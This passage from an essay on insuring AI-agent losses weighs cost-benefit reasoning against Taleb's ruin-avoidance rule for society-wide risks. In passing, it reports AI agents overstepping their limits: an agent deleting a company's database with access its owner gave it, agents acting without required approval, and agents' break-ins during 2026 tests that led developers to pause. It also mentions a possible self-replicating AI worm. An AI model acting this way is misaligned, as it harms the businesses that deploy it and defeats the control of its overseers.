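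In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard policies for much of the American market followed with three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes a company's general liability coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more and more insurers file to use the exclusions. The organization is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

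Most insurers that cover hacking are instead clarifying that existing policies still apply when AI is involved, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually require a security event, such as an intruder gaining access, and an agent can do damage with access that its owner gave it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the PocketOS deletion as an example of a loss with no attacker and so possibly no valid claim. According to the same article, an insurer offering $5 million of total cover may pay only $500,000 for AI losses.

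A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Armilla, a specialist, tests a client's models first and turns down some uses, including medical diagnosis, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Starting in January 2027, Cowbell plans to cover small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy applies when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

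These limits may be enough for a small company that uses an agent, but they are tiny for a company that develops one. Specialist insurers, who have an interest in high estimates because they sell the cover, put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million limit would pay only 0.5% of a $10 billion claim, and the head of one specialist insurer says that cover in the billions does not exist.

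The main obstacle to insurance is correlated losses. An Aon executive has said that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one widely used model. If 10,000 businesses each claimed $1.5 million, the total would be $15 billion, about the size of the global cyber insurance market in 2025, by Munich Re's estimate.

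Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. Victims would then be more likely to be compensated, but a developer's own loss would be as limited as before. The guarantee could therefore correct the incentives that Shavell described only if it came with a price or safety conditions. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that the leading developers jointly own an insurer. With their own money at risk, they would have a reason to enforce standards and examine each other's incidents.

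Insurers may also demand controls as a condition of cover. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* lists permission limits, human approval above certain thresholds, monitoring and audit trails. Shavell's analysis suggests that this will work best for precautions an insurer can verify. An insurer can fairly easily check whether an agent can delete the backups, but it is much harder to check how a new model will behave in an untested situation.

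### Why developers paused

In response to break-ins by their agents during tests in 2026, OpenAI paused training more than once and shelved a planned release, and Anthropic paused some of its evaluations. According to Claims Journal, the incidents had caused no reported damage, so they were closer to near misses than to disasters.

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can explain this just as well as an absolute refusal to risk ruin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $1 trillion and a month's pause costs it $5 billion. The pause is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of destroying the company by more than half a percentage point. If the same failure would also do $10 trillion of harm to other people, and the developer counts that harm in full, a reduction of about 0.045 percentage points is enough.

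The two kinds of reasoning would lead to different decisions about when to resume. A company that weighs risks against benefits resumes once it judges further delay to be worse than the remaining risk. A ruin-averse company sets a limit on the hazard in advance and stays below it, however much it loses by doing so. A temporary pause is consistent with both. A developer that stayed paused while a competitor overtook it would be better evidence of ruin aversion.

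Developers seem to care about what they would lose by stopping alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a controlled slowdown and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. If five developers each create a 0.1 percent chance of a society-wide disaster, one that stops alone gives up its lead and reduces the total only from about 0.5 to 0.4 percent. If all five stop together, none falls behind and the whole risk disappears.

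Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale lists "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor. Companies list risk factors to warn investors about what could make their shares lose value, and a shareholder loses no more money if humanity ends than if the shares become worthless for any other reason.

Anthropic is also lobbying for a law that would let a court block the release of a model that could cause $1 billion of damage or kill or injure more than 50 people. A billion dollars is more than twice the loss that nearly bankrupted Knight, but society regularly absorbs losses of that size, so the threshold would apply well before society was in danger.

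### A separate rule for society

Taleb and colleagues argue that a society should not use cost-benefit analysis for risks that could ruin it. They accept that method for harm that stays local, even when it is severe, and they leave most personal gambles to personal preference. But if a policy could cause irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, they argue that a government should reject it unless its safety is scientifically near-certain, with the burden of proof on those who propose it.

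They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Total destruction lasts forever, so they count it as infinite harm. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. A society also can't wait for evidence, because the first clear evidence of ruin would be the ruin itself. On this view, doubts about a scientific model call for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and a society that has been destroyed can't benefit from the good ones.

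Taleb and colleagues apply the rule to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but people have studied the risks at length and the damage from a small number of power plants stays local, so cost-benefit analysis is appropriate. Genetically modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and most people eat them in some form. They therefore want severe limits on modified crops but not on modest amounts of nuclear power.

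One common reply is that such a rule forbids everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle years earlier, because regulation creates risks too. Banning a crop might slightly increase the chance of a famine that leads to war. If every chance of ruin is infinitely bad, banning the crop is as bad as growing it, just as logarithmic utility gives the same score to every option that could leave a person with nothing.

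Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the evidence that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to record it. Treating small probabilities as zero also changes the rule. Somebody has to decide how small is small enough, and infinite harm alone no longer determines whether a risk is acceptable.

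The harm from destroying a society may be finite. If other dangers give a society a one-in-1,000 chance of ending each year, its expected future is about 1,000 years. A policy with a single one-in-10,000 chance of destroying it shortens that future by a tenth of a year on average, or about five weeks for everyone. That is an enormous loss, but a large enough benefit could justify it. If the policy carried the same risk every year, it would shorten the expected future by about 90 years. An ordinary expected-value calculation can therefore support great caution without assuming infinite harm, as long as it includes the whole future and every repetition of the risk.

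Other critics could accept the rule but dispute where it applies. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed genetically modified crops and found no substantiated evidence that those on the market posed a greater risk to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would answer that an absence of recorded harm proves little about a rare disaster. That is true, but it applies to many new technologies, so it can't by itself show that the rule should cover modified crops and exclude small nuclear plants.

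The strongest case for a separate rule is practical. Cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of the hazard, and supporting an estimate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A company can run those trials on a copy of its database, but society-wide risks cannot be tested this way. When the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, a simple ban may do less damage than relying on a precise calculation. This argument supports a strict limit on irreversible, society-wide risks without treating any harm as infinite.

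Most of what AI agents do today would fall outside such a limit. Deleting a database, for example, harms one company and its customers. Software that copied itself between networks would be more like a crop that spreads in the wild, because nobody could be sure of recalling it. Anthropic has said that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centers. Applying the rule to such a worm requires knowing whether it could permanently damage a society or only a great many computers.
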